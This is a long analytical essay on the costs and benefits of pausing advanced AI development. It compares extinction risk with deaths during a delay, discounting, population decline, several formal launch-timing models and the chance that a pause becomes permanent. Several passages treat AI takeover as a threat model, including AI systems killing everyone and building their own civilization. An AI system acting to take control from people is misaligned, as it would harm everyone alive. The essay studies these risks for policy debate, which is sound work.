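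Old age usually limits how long a person lives, and a pause does not give a 75-year-old an extra year to make up for the one spent waiting. A delay can therefore be a real loss to the people alive during it, even if humanity as a whole loses little or nothing.

An AI pause also would not delay everything, since safety research, ageing and the fall in births would continue. Ord points out that it may be good to advance some kinds of progress, such as better institutions, while delaying others. His analysis does not support stopping progress permanently, and he describes himself as an advocate for progress who hopes to repair the gap in the argument.

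Low fertility could end civilization at a date that an AI pause would not change. Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate in *With a Whimper* that if world fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 10 million a year by 2445. They suggest that a population so small might struggle to maintain a complex economy or survive a disaster. If civilization ended around then, a one-year pause would leave one year less, out of roughly 420, to enjoy AI's benefits. Later improvements would also arrive a year late, but the delay would affect fewer and fewer people, so the total loss would be smaller than if the population stayed constant.

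### Can anyone predict effects so far ahead?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues that decisions about AI should not rest on the far future. The essay responds to longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future deserve great moral weight. Barnett writes that experts still disagree about what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so nobody can credibly predict what an AI policy will do over billions of years.

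Tarsney examines this objection in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, using models in which it is harder to make a predictable difference further into the future. The case for longtermism holds up well for someone who simply maximizes expected value, but it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

Barnett's main objection is that an asteroid could leave Earth lifeless, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and build a civilization of their own, which might settle the stars. Barnett calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be a disaster for the 8 billion people alive, but it would not leave the universe empty, so Barnett weighs the lives AI might take against the lives it might save.

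On this basis, Barnett would accept a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one. Each percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths, while about 62 million people die each year from all causes. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk by more than about 0.8 points. If AI could prevent 10 percent of deaths, a reduction of 0.08 points would be enough. These figures leave out economic growth, but they show that a short pause can be worthwhile even if only people alive today count.

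Barnett nevertheless opposes a pause, mainly because he thinks that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that waiting would not reduce the risk much. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, found the faults and fixed them, and Barnett expects the same of AI. The comparison is weak for extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. A pause on new frontier models would also leave existing ones in use, so some learning from use would continue.

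In later online comments, Barnett adds a moral objection. He writes that if 10^23 potential people count, "billions of real, existing people effectively become a rounding error", and he would reject that view even if AI were riskier than he thinks. He also argues that a government that blocks a cure harms the patients who die without it, whereas someone who chooses not to work on the cure does not. By that argument, a legal pause would harm patients but a company's voluntary pause would not, even though the same patients might die in both cases.

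Barnett also cites falling birth rates as evidence that most people put their living families ahead of distant descendants. But birth rates are weak evidence of what people want for humanity because, as Geruso and Spears point out, a couple can choose the size of its own family but not the world's average. Someone can have one child and still hope that humanity flourishes for another million years.

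Barnett and a reader, Denkenberger, debated the idea of a replacement catastrophe in the comments on Barnett's essay. Denkenberger argued that a universe run by AI would almost certainly be better or worse than one run by humans, so even a small difference in value would matter enormously over billions of years. Barnett answered that humans might lose control later anyway, in which case preventing a takeover now would only postpone that loss. Denkenberger replied that this removes the long-term stakes only if the later loss of control is practically certain. If it is 99 percent likely, preventing a takeover now still preserves a 1 percent chance of lasting human control.

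William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) gives the best reply to the claim that long-term effects eventually fade. MacAskill accepts that AI systems would probably continue to build a civilization after a takeover. He also thinks that another intelligent species, or aliens, might eventually replace humanity if it went extinct, which could make preventing extinction perhaps 75 percent less valuable than it first appears. That reduction would still leave 2.5 million of Bostrom's 10 million years.

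MacAskill then explains why the world may become less changeable than it has been. Rulers have always died, and their successors have wanted different things. With advanced AI, a government could train a system to enforce its constitution, store copies in several places and use the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. Rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but still settles in one slot. He expects uncertainty about the future's value to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

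If MacAskill is right, choices made around the arrival of advanced AI could have permanent effects, but a pause could make those effects better or worse. It could give democratic governments time to agree on safeguards, or give an authoritarian state time to catch up and impose its own values. MacAskill says a lasting effect should guide a decision only if it is predictably good or bad, and this is the hardest requirement for either side to meet. The chance that AI kills people now alive is easier to act on, because estimating it doesn't require forecasting the next billion years.

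### Discounting the future

Economists often discount future benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive. At a discount rate of 1 percent a year, a benefit 100 years from now counts about 37 percent as much as the same benefit today.

Ord considers several reasons to discount later benefits. Money is worth less to people who will be richer, and people can invest money they receive early, but these are reasons to discount money, not well-being. Humanity might also die out before a benefit arrives, but we can include that risk directly, as in the survival formula above. The moral disagreement is about pure time preference, which means caring less about someone's well-being only because it comes later. Ord rejects it, citing evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when others receive a benefit. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley also hold, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*,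 that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens.

Pure time preference greatly changes Bostrom's result. If AI brings the same benefit every year once it arrives, a delay of D years at a discount rate ρ loses a share 1 − e^(−ρD) of the total value. The table shows by how many percentage points a delay must reduce existential risk to make up for this loss, if humanity is certain to survive after the delay. The first row has no discounting and benefits that last a billion years.

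| Annual discount rate | 1-year delay | 5-year delay | 30-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0000001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000003 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 4.9 | 26 |
| 3% | 3.0 | 14 | 59 |

At a discount rate of 1 percent, a one-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of about one year, not 10 million. Discounting can also reverse Ord's result for a moving end. Without discounting, the delay in the five-century example raises total value from 150 to 160. If each century counts for half as much as the one before, the same delay lowers the total from about 36 to 28. Forethought's essay describes the resulting case for faster progress as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

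A high discount rate increases the loss from waiting for AI, but it also weakens the argument from population decline, because most of the harm from that decline is far in the future. At 3 percent a year, a loss in the mid-2080s, when the UN expects the world's population to peak, counts for about a sixth as much as the same loss today, and a loss a century from now counts for about a twentieth.

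### People who are never born

About 120 billion people have been born so far. If world fertility stayed at 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more would ever be born, according to Geruso and Spears. A stable population of 10 billion would have 30 billion births in a few centuries and could then continue for millions of years.

On the total utilitarian view, the missing lives are an immense loss if they would have been good. On the person-affecting view, they are no loss, because no one exists who has missed out. Low fertility can still hurt existing people, for example by leaving them with too few carers.

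This is a problem for anyone who cites both depopulation and the urgency of AI. The view that makes depopulation most serious also provides the strongest reason to accept a short delay for safety. On the person-affecting view, the delay is worse, but a decline that mostly affects people not yet born matters little. Someone can give some weight to both views, but the main reason to hurry is then the people who would die during the wait.

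A short AI delay changes how many people are born only if AI would have raised the number of births. Geruso and Spears mention the hope that robotic wombs and "synthetic nannies" could one day do some of the work of having and raising children, but they doubt that anyone should be confident of this within 300 years. They explain that nobody knows why fertility is falling almost everywhere, so it is hard to say whether AI could reverse the fall. AI could even reduce births if it makes countries richer, since fertility has tended to fall as countries become richer and better educated.

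If AI did raise births, even a one-year delay could matter a great deal on the impersonal view. Suppose fertility is 1.66 and AI would immediately raise it to replacement. At 1.66, each generation is about 19 percent smaller than the last, a decline of about 0.7 percent a year. A one-year delay would leave the population about 0.7 percent smaller when it stabilized. If it never caught up, every later generation would be smaller by the same proportion. Ord calls a permanent proportional loss like this a diminution. On the total view, it would be as bad as losing 0.7 percent of humanity's whole future, or roughly as bad as adding 0.7 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

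That result depends on AI raising births as soon as it arrives and on the population never making up the difference. If people later settled new places and multiplied until they filled the available space, the population would eventually reach the same size despite the delay, and the loss would be temporary.

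## How do formal models choose the length of a delay?

Delaying AI means losing lives and income, but it may make AI safer. Several economists and philosophers have built models that weigh these losses against the gain in safety and solve for the best time to launch a superintelligent AI. In most of them, safety work during the delay lowers the risk of catastrophe, but each year of waiting adds to the losses. The models differ in how large those yearly losses are, and the best delay ranges from zero to several centuries.

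### A rule for when to stop waiting

Damon Binder published one of the simplest models in 2021. As Bostrom summarizes it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The background hazard is the yearly chance, before advanced AI arrives, of dying or of a civilization-wide disaster.

A short derivation shows how this works. Let p_0 be the chance that a launch today ends in catastrophe. If safety work reduces that risk at a steady rate s, a launch after t years carries a risk of p_0 × e^(−st). If the background hazard is m, the chance of surviving the wait is e^(−mt). Suppose that life before AI counts for nothing beside the life that follows. The aim is then to maximize the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch:

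e^(−mt) × (1 − p_0 × e^(−st))

Write p for the risk at the moment of launch. Waiting a little longer raises the chance of a safe launch at a proportional rate of s × p ÷ (1 − p), and lowers the chance of living to see it at a rate of m. The two balance when

p = m ÷ (s + m)

If a launch today has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, safety work reduces that risk by 10 percent a year, and the background hazard is 2.5 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 20 percent, which takes about 9 years.

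| Years waited | Chance of surviving the wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 45.2% | 53.4% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 30.3% | 61.5% |
| 9.2 | 79.5% | 20.0% | 63.6% |
| 15 | 68.7% | 11.2% | 61.1% |
| 30 | 47.2% | 2.5% | 46.1% |

Launching four years before the best date or six years after it lowers the chance of survival by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

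The choice of hazard matters much more. A hazard of 2.5 percent a year corresponds to 40 remaining years of life, roughly the average for people now alive. But only about 0.76 percent of the world's population dies each year, because most people are still far from old age. At that rate the formula gives a wait of almost 20 years. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Still, a constant 2.5 percent overstates deaths during a short pause. For someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival, the relevant hazard is the chance of a disaster that ends civilization. If that is 0.1 percent a year, the best wait is 39 years, and the risk at launch should be about 1 percent.

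### Bostrom's model of people now alive

Bostrom's 2026 paper takes the person-affecting view, and begins with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

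(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. Bostrom therefore compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, not to Russian roulette. The threshold depends heavily on how much longer people would live, and would fall to 33 percent if AI added only 20 years to the average life.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next lets the launch wait while safety improves. Unlike the simple rule, this version counts the years people live before the launch. Launching is best when

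p = (m_0 − m_1) ÷ (m_0 + s)

where m_0 is the death rate before AI (1 in 40 a year) and m_1 the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400). Counting those earlier years makes waiting slightly more attractive. With a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results. A reader who rebuilt the model found an error in one published entry. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is 31.4 years, not the published 14.3.

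| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Most of the waits are shorter than ten years. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly. If safety hardly improves, waiting longer reduces the risk very little, and people die in the meantime. The waits are longest when the risk is high and safety improves slowly, but enough to justify the delay.

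Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one after another. The next table shows their effect when the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| Assumptions | 20% risk today | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also, life after AI is twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also, people are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

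In Bostrom's basic model, discounting lengthens the wait, although it increased the loss from waiting when AI brought the same benefit every year. AI in this model makes lives longer but not better, so most of the gain lies centuries away, and discounting shrinks it. People who died in a failed launch would lose the next few decades, which keep most of their value after discounting. If life after AI is much better, discounting can shorten the wait, because impatient people want to reach that life sooner.

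Bostrom's model includes risk aversion because few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He bases its strength on studies of how people value extra years of life. Risk aversion lengthens the best delay only modestly, and under the best policy in all three cases, the launch still has about an 18 to 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

### Why a pause may be worth more later

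The discussion so far assumes that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks that safety research will instead progress fastest just after developers have built the dangerous system but before they release it widely. Researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help with their work, rather than studying only its weaker predecessors. He expects progress to slow later because they will make the easiest discoveries first.

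In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that. The best pause after completion is 3.6 months if the risk today is 5 percent, 9.4 months if it is 20 percent, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent.

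A risk that started at 50 percent would fall to about 39 percent by the time the system was ready, and to 20 percent after the pause. But if developers could build the system immediately, the best policy would be to do so and then pause for the same 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". They would launch five years earlier, at a risk of about 26 percent.

This result is the most favourable to the short pauses AI companies now discuss, but it depends on untested assumptions. Bostrom assumed the burst of safety progress for illustration. The policy also requires developers to stop when they have a finished system and competition is strongest, and Bostrom acknowledges that a company can pause alone only while its lead lasts.

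During a pause, developers would also learn whether their system was dangerous. In another version of the model, they don't know the initial risk and run occasional tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In a scenario where the system already exists and safety improves faster, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, because developers can release a system early if it does well. Bostrom concludes that developers should commit to a policy that responds to evidence instead of committing to a date.

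With better medicine, fewer people would die during a delay. If death rates before the launch fell to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause in the five-year scenario would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a 50 percent risk. In reply to readers who thought the paper neglected other ways to extend life, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch.

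The best launch date also differs between people. By the simple rule, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch immediately at a 50 percent risk, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 12 or 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old or ill, would therefore favour an earlier launch.

### Objections to counting only existing people

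One of the sharpest objections to Bostrom's paper concerns a footnote that allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. The reader who rebuilt Bostrom's model pointed out that, in the simplest model, this makes a 97 percent chance of killing everyone no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first one worse, because the survivors of the second could rebuild.

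Bostrom replied that the 97 percent figure only shows when life expectancy rises and doesn't establish which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop, even if the expected deaths are equal. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32 percent.

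The same reader suspected that following the model would postpone the launch for ever. If the best wait is three years today, it might still be three years when someone runs the model again next year. This doesn't happen as long as safety keeps improving, because the rule sets the level of risk at which to launch. After one year of the nine-year wait, the risk has fallen from 50 to 45 percent and about eight years remain.

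In a separate comment, this reader calculated how launch dates would change if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and by Bostrom's formula the risk at launch drops from about 19 to 6 percent. Every launch date in the basic timing table moves at least four years later. A small concern for the future therefore changes the launch date more than Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion does.

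Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom's whole approach because it leaves out future generations and measures people's interests by the length and quality of their lives instead of asking what they want. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom can disown the conclusions whenever someone challenges them, by pointing to the paper's stated restriction to existing people. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Haggstrom would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

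In the online discussion, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view is not necessarily right, all things considered, but may be part of a more plausible view. He therefore thought it worth working out what it implies, as his earlier papers did for the impersonal view. He also argued that analysing the trade-offs does not settle who should make the decision. This is a reasonable defence of the calculations but a weaker one of the paper's conclusion, which calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only if future generations don't count.

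### When the benefit is economic growth

Most of the gain in Bostrom's models comes from longer lives. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk people should accept for higher incomes. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

In the simpler of two models, a society can run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing human extinction. The society chooses how many years to run it. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. Society should switch the AI off when

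v = growth rate ÷ yearly risk of extinction

which is 10 in this example. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Jones measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls with a number γ. If γ is 1, v rises by the natural logarithm of consumption, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57 percent, so society runs the AI for 4.5 years at a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio is only 5 and society should never switch the AI on, whichever value of γ is right.

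In Jones's second model, the risk occurs once, when AI is adopted, and AI can also reduce deaths. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| The same, and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

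When γ is 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, and even infinite consumption adds little to the well-being of people who already live comfortably. Population decline threatens living standards, but on these assumptions higher living standards can justify only a small risk of extinction, which weakens the economic argument for hurrying. Medical benefits can justify a much larger risk because extra years of life do not lose value in the same way.

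Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces deaths. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't reduce deaths, because more is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, it rises from 30 to 91 percent, because Jones adds up the well-being of everyone who ever lives, and with a fixed birth rate, fewer deaths mean a larger population in every later year.

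In Jones's model, society cannot wait for a safer AI. Houlden (2024), in a follow-up also titled *The AI Dilemma*, adds that option and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year when the AI is off. That growth makes the AI less necessary. With γ near 1, it cuts the best length of time to run the AI in one case from 37 years to 15.

Houlden then tests a six-month pause before society switches on an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk. The pause lowers the yearly risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. It improves welfare only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 percent, and the losses in other cases are about 0.4 percent. Houlden attributes the losses to discounting, since the benefits of growth arrive later.

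When society could choose the length of the pause, the best choice in most of Houlden's original results was no pause, though some results had pauses of 5 and 13 years. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found the best answer near its starting point instead of the best overall. The corrected version finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so the original no-pause results are poor evidence against pausing.

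### Risk per month and risk per step

A slower pace reduces some kinds of risk and increases others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of operating existing models, which builds up with every month of use, from the risk of training a stronger model, which comes with each advance. According to Gan, a 2026 paper by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly separates risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. In earlier work, summarized by Bostrom, Aschenbrenner argued that faster growth can raise humanity's long-run chance of survival because a richer world can spend more on safety. Growth would then shorten the period between inventing weapons that could destroy civilization and being able to afford protection from them.

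Suppose that AI has to advance through ten steps, each with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and that operating the models adds another 1 percent a year. If the ten steps take five years, the total risk is 14 percent. If they take ten years and nothing else changes, it is 18 percent, because the models operate for five more years. The slower schedule is safer only if developers use the extra time to cut the risk of each step by more than half.

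Whether a pause lowers the total risk therefore depends on what companies do during it. In a simplified version of Gan's model, an extra month of pause helps if

k × H > h

where H is the risk still to come, k is the share of it that a month of safety research removes, and h is the monthly risk from models already in use. Gan describes the condition in the full model as a version of Binder's and Bostrom's. If a company spends the whole pause serving customers and does no safety research, k is zero and the pause only adds risk.

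Growing computing power can make the effective delay shorter than the pause. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months and, at full speed, the most dangerous stage of development lasts 18 months. If the company pauses for a year at the start, it resumes with four times as much computing power. If this doubles the speed of research, the stage then takes about 11 months, so the company finishes only about five months later than it would have without the pause.

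The company could instead follow its original schedule a year late. It would then need only an eighth of its computing power for improving its models, instead of half, and could put much of the rest into safety research. Gan calls this strategy "learn-then-replay". It makes a pause more useful, but only if the company doesn't rush to catch up.

Gan applies the model to two promises that governments might make jointly: a limit on the monthly risk, and a maximum delay of 12 months. The inputs come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, including a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. Safety research would have to cut the final model's risk by a factor of 57, which would take at least 17 months at the assumed rate of progress, even if all computing power went to safety. Development may last up to 30 months, so governments can keep both promises only if safety research is at least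 57 percent as productive as assumed. If it is somewhat more productive than that minimum, learn-then-replay reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

### Adding a falling population

None of these models includes the loss of researchers or ideas from a falling population. Bostrom's has no births, and Gan's has companies and computing power but no population. Jones allows the population to shrink at a constant rate, but in the simpler model this only changes how much weight the future gets. It does not affect the decision, because the weight multiplies the benefit and the risk equally. Houlden considers an AI that makes the population grow while it is running. Each percentage point of extra growth then offsets a percentage point of yearly extinction risk.

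The simple waiting rule can include population decline as an extra yearly loss. Suppose that each year of waiting permanently reduces the value of the future by a share d, and that the loss stops when AI arrives. The rule becomes

p = (m + d) ÷ (s + m + d)

The table is an illustration, not a result from any of the papers. As before, it starts from a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year.

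| Yearly loss from population decline | Best wait with a 2.5% background hazard | Best wait with a 0.1% background hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 years | 39.2 years |
| 0.02% | 9.1 years | 37.4 years |
| 0.5% | 7.7 years | 21.8 years |

If the population shrinks by 1 percent a year, the loss in the Jones population model averages roughly 0.02 percent a year over the first five years. A loss of that size shortens the nine-year wait by about three weeks. The loss grows as the decline continues, and by the ninth year it is about 0.06 percent a year, which would shorten the wait by about ten weeks.

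A population decline of 0.5 percent a year shortens the wait by about 17 months, but only if we count the missing people themselves as a loss and assume that AI would end the decline at once. Someone who counts missing people takes the impersonal view, and should probably use the lower background hazard. With that hazard, population decline shortens the wait by 17 years but still leaves a wait of almost 22 years.

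On the person-affecting view, ageing matters more than the missing ideas. If the average person had 35 years left instead of 40, the background hazard would rise to about 2.9 percent and the best delay would be about a year shorter.

### How much risk does a delay remove?

The models use fairly similar calculations and differ mainly in s, the rate at which waiting makes AI safer. The table below keeps the 50 percent risk and the 2.5 percent background hazard fixed and varies only s. The last row uses the rate Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments for a company that puts all its computing power into safety.

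| Rate at which risk falls | Best wait | Effect of a one-year delay on the chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | None | −0.7 points |
| 5% a year | 8.1 years | +1.1 points |
| 10% a year | 9.2 years | +3.4 points |
| 50% a year | 4.7 years | +18 points |
| By half every 2.9 months | 1.4 years | +45 points |

Barnett, who expects AI to become safe mainly through use, would place the true rate near the top of this table. He also starts from a much lower risk, so a delay can remove less of it. If the risk today were 5 percent, waiting would be worthwhile only if the risk were falling at a rate of at least about 48 percent a year. At the world's actual death rate, the minimum would be 14 percent.

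The AI Futures Project's judgments imply both a high risk and rapid progress for a company that devotes itself to safety. But as Gan observes, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Houlden argues that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer without investment in safety research, so how quickly the risk falls during a delay depends partly on what governments and companies choose to do. Two people who agree that a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk could still disagree by about 45 percentage points over how much a year of waiting would reduce it.

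## Could a short delay become permanent?

The models in the previous section assume that advanced AI will be launched on the chosen date. But a pause may last longer than planned, and even a small chance that it never ends can mean a larger expected loss than a wait of a few years.

### What a small chance of permanence costs

On Bostrom's figures of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, people now alive would lose an average of 1,360 years each if it were never built. If a two-year pause ends on time, only those who die during it lose that much. At a death rate of 1 in 40 a year, they make up 4.9 percent of the population, so the average loss is about 66 years. The average loss from a permanent ban is about 20 times as large, so a 5 percent chance that the pause becomes permanent roughly doubles the expected loss.

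The pause may also make AI safer. Let p_0 be the chance that a launch today kills everyone, p_1 the chance after two years of safety work, and q the chance that the pause never ends. The pause raises life expectancy if

2 + 0.95 × [(1 − q) × (1 − p_1) × 1,400 + q × 40] > (1 − p_0) × 1,400

The 2 stands for the years people live during the pause, and 0.95 is the share who survive it.

For someone who counts all future generations, what matters is almost entirely the chance of reaching a long future. If a world that never builds AI is worth a share v of one that builds it safely, the pause is worthwhile when

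(1 − q) × (1 − p_1) + q × v > 1 − p_0

The table gives the highest chance of permanence at which a two-year pause is still worthwhile. The risks are illustrative assumptions, not anyone's estimates.

| Risk today, and after the pause | Counting people now alive | Counting all generations, if a world without AI is worth nothing | Counting all generations, if it is worth half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
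| 5%, then 4% | Never worthwhile | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 20%, then 15% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 14% |
| 20%, then 10% | 6.9% | 11% | 25% |
| 50%, then 40% | 13% | 17% | Any chance below 100% |

If a two-year delay cuts the risk from 20 to 15 percent, a 1.3 percent chance that the delay becomes permanent cancels the gain for people now alive. A much larger chance would be acceptable if the risk today is high, or if humanity could still have a good future without AI.

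The two views also differ on how long a pause must last to count as permanent. At Bostrom's death rate, 53 percent of the people now alive would die during a thirty-year pause, so for them it might as well be permanent. Someone who expects humanity to last a million years could regard even a 300-year pause as a small loss.

### How a pause could harden

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In the last, a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without formally making it permanent. Two other items could contribute to this. The pause could cause a recession that leaves people pessimistic and more inclined to fight over limited resources. Governments could also build a strong control apparatus to enforce the pause, which might push the future in a totalitarian direction. Officials could then use that apparatus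 to keep the ban in place after the original reasons for it are gone.

Many of the other items describe a pause that is too weak or badly timed. AI development could move underground, to less scrupulous companies and states, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. Countries that signed an agreement could cheat. Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ends. In an extreme case, the pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody could control it. A pause that comes too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to try again when a pause would help.

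Bostrom gives no probabilities for these outcomes, and some of them exclude each other, since a pause that lasts forever can't end in a sudden leap. He also mentions possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research.

The essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) describes how a pause could become permanent for economic reasons. It attributes AI progress to Moore's law (the long-run improvement of computer chips) and rapidly growing investment. Investment depends on momentum, borrowing costs and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum, and wolajacy expects an "AI winter" to follow, in which funding dries up and only Moore's law drives progress. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk, and now may be the best chance humanity will ever have to build it.

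Progress that relied on Moore's law would be slow but would not stop. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every six months today and would double every two years with better chips alone. A thousandfold increase would then take 20 years instead of five. Population decline could lengthen this delay, since each doubling of chip density has needed more researchers than the last.

The argument leaves out better algorithms. It may also overstate how much investment would fall, since companies still selling their existing models would have a reason to buy chips. They would probably buy fewer, though, because some of today's spending is a bet on future models.

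Some plans for a pause include the option of making it indefinite. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes a global pause "hopefully lasting decades", which people would use to research alignment or ways to increase human intelligence, or else to "fortify" the pause so that it could last indefinitely.

### Why people might restart

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that a halt to AI development would last extremely long. Grace compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Grace argues that if AI is as good as its supporters believe, people won't forget about it. Grace also finds it odd to assume that today's society is so much more capable of acting than future ones that it must make the decision itself.

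Even a small yearly chance of ending a pause makes a permanent one unlikely, though the pause could still last a lifetime. Suppose that once a pause has served its purpose, there is a 1 percent chance each year that people end it. It would then have about a 60 percent chance of lasting another fifty years, but less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting another thousand. A pause can become permanent only if the yearly chance of ending it falls towards zero. That might happen under an entrenched government that wants to keep the ban, or if people lose the ability to build AI.

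The comparison with fire is also imperfect because people know when they are cold, but patients may not know that a more advanced AI would have cured them. Patients are therefore less likely to campaign to end the pause than people whose jobs or safety seem to depend on it are to campaign to keep it.

Even supporters of a treaty with no end date want people to build superintelligence eventually. Yudkowsky writes in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he and Soares would consider it "a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They reject the idea that humanity must build it now or never, and want to take the time to build it safely. However, the officials who inherit a treaty may not share the aims of the people who proposed it.

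A pause can also include a way to restart development, as Irving's conditional pause does. A law imposing a pause could expire unless legislators voted to renew it.

### How long could rival countries keep a pause going?

If one country stops, others can still build AI, so a lasting worldwide halt requires rivals to cooperate. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models how long two rivals could cooperate when one is six months behind the other. At first, the follower gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

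Under an agreement, both countries stop capability research but continue safety research. The gap between their AI systems' capabilities stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats later has more chips to cheat with. The country that is behind could secretly catch up in 12 months if it started cheating when the pause began, but in only 5.7 months if it started two years later. That would give the leading country less time to discover the cheating and respond.

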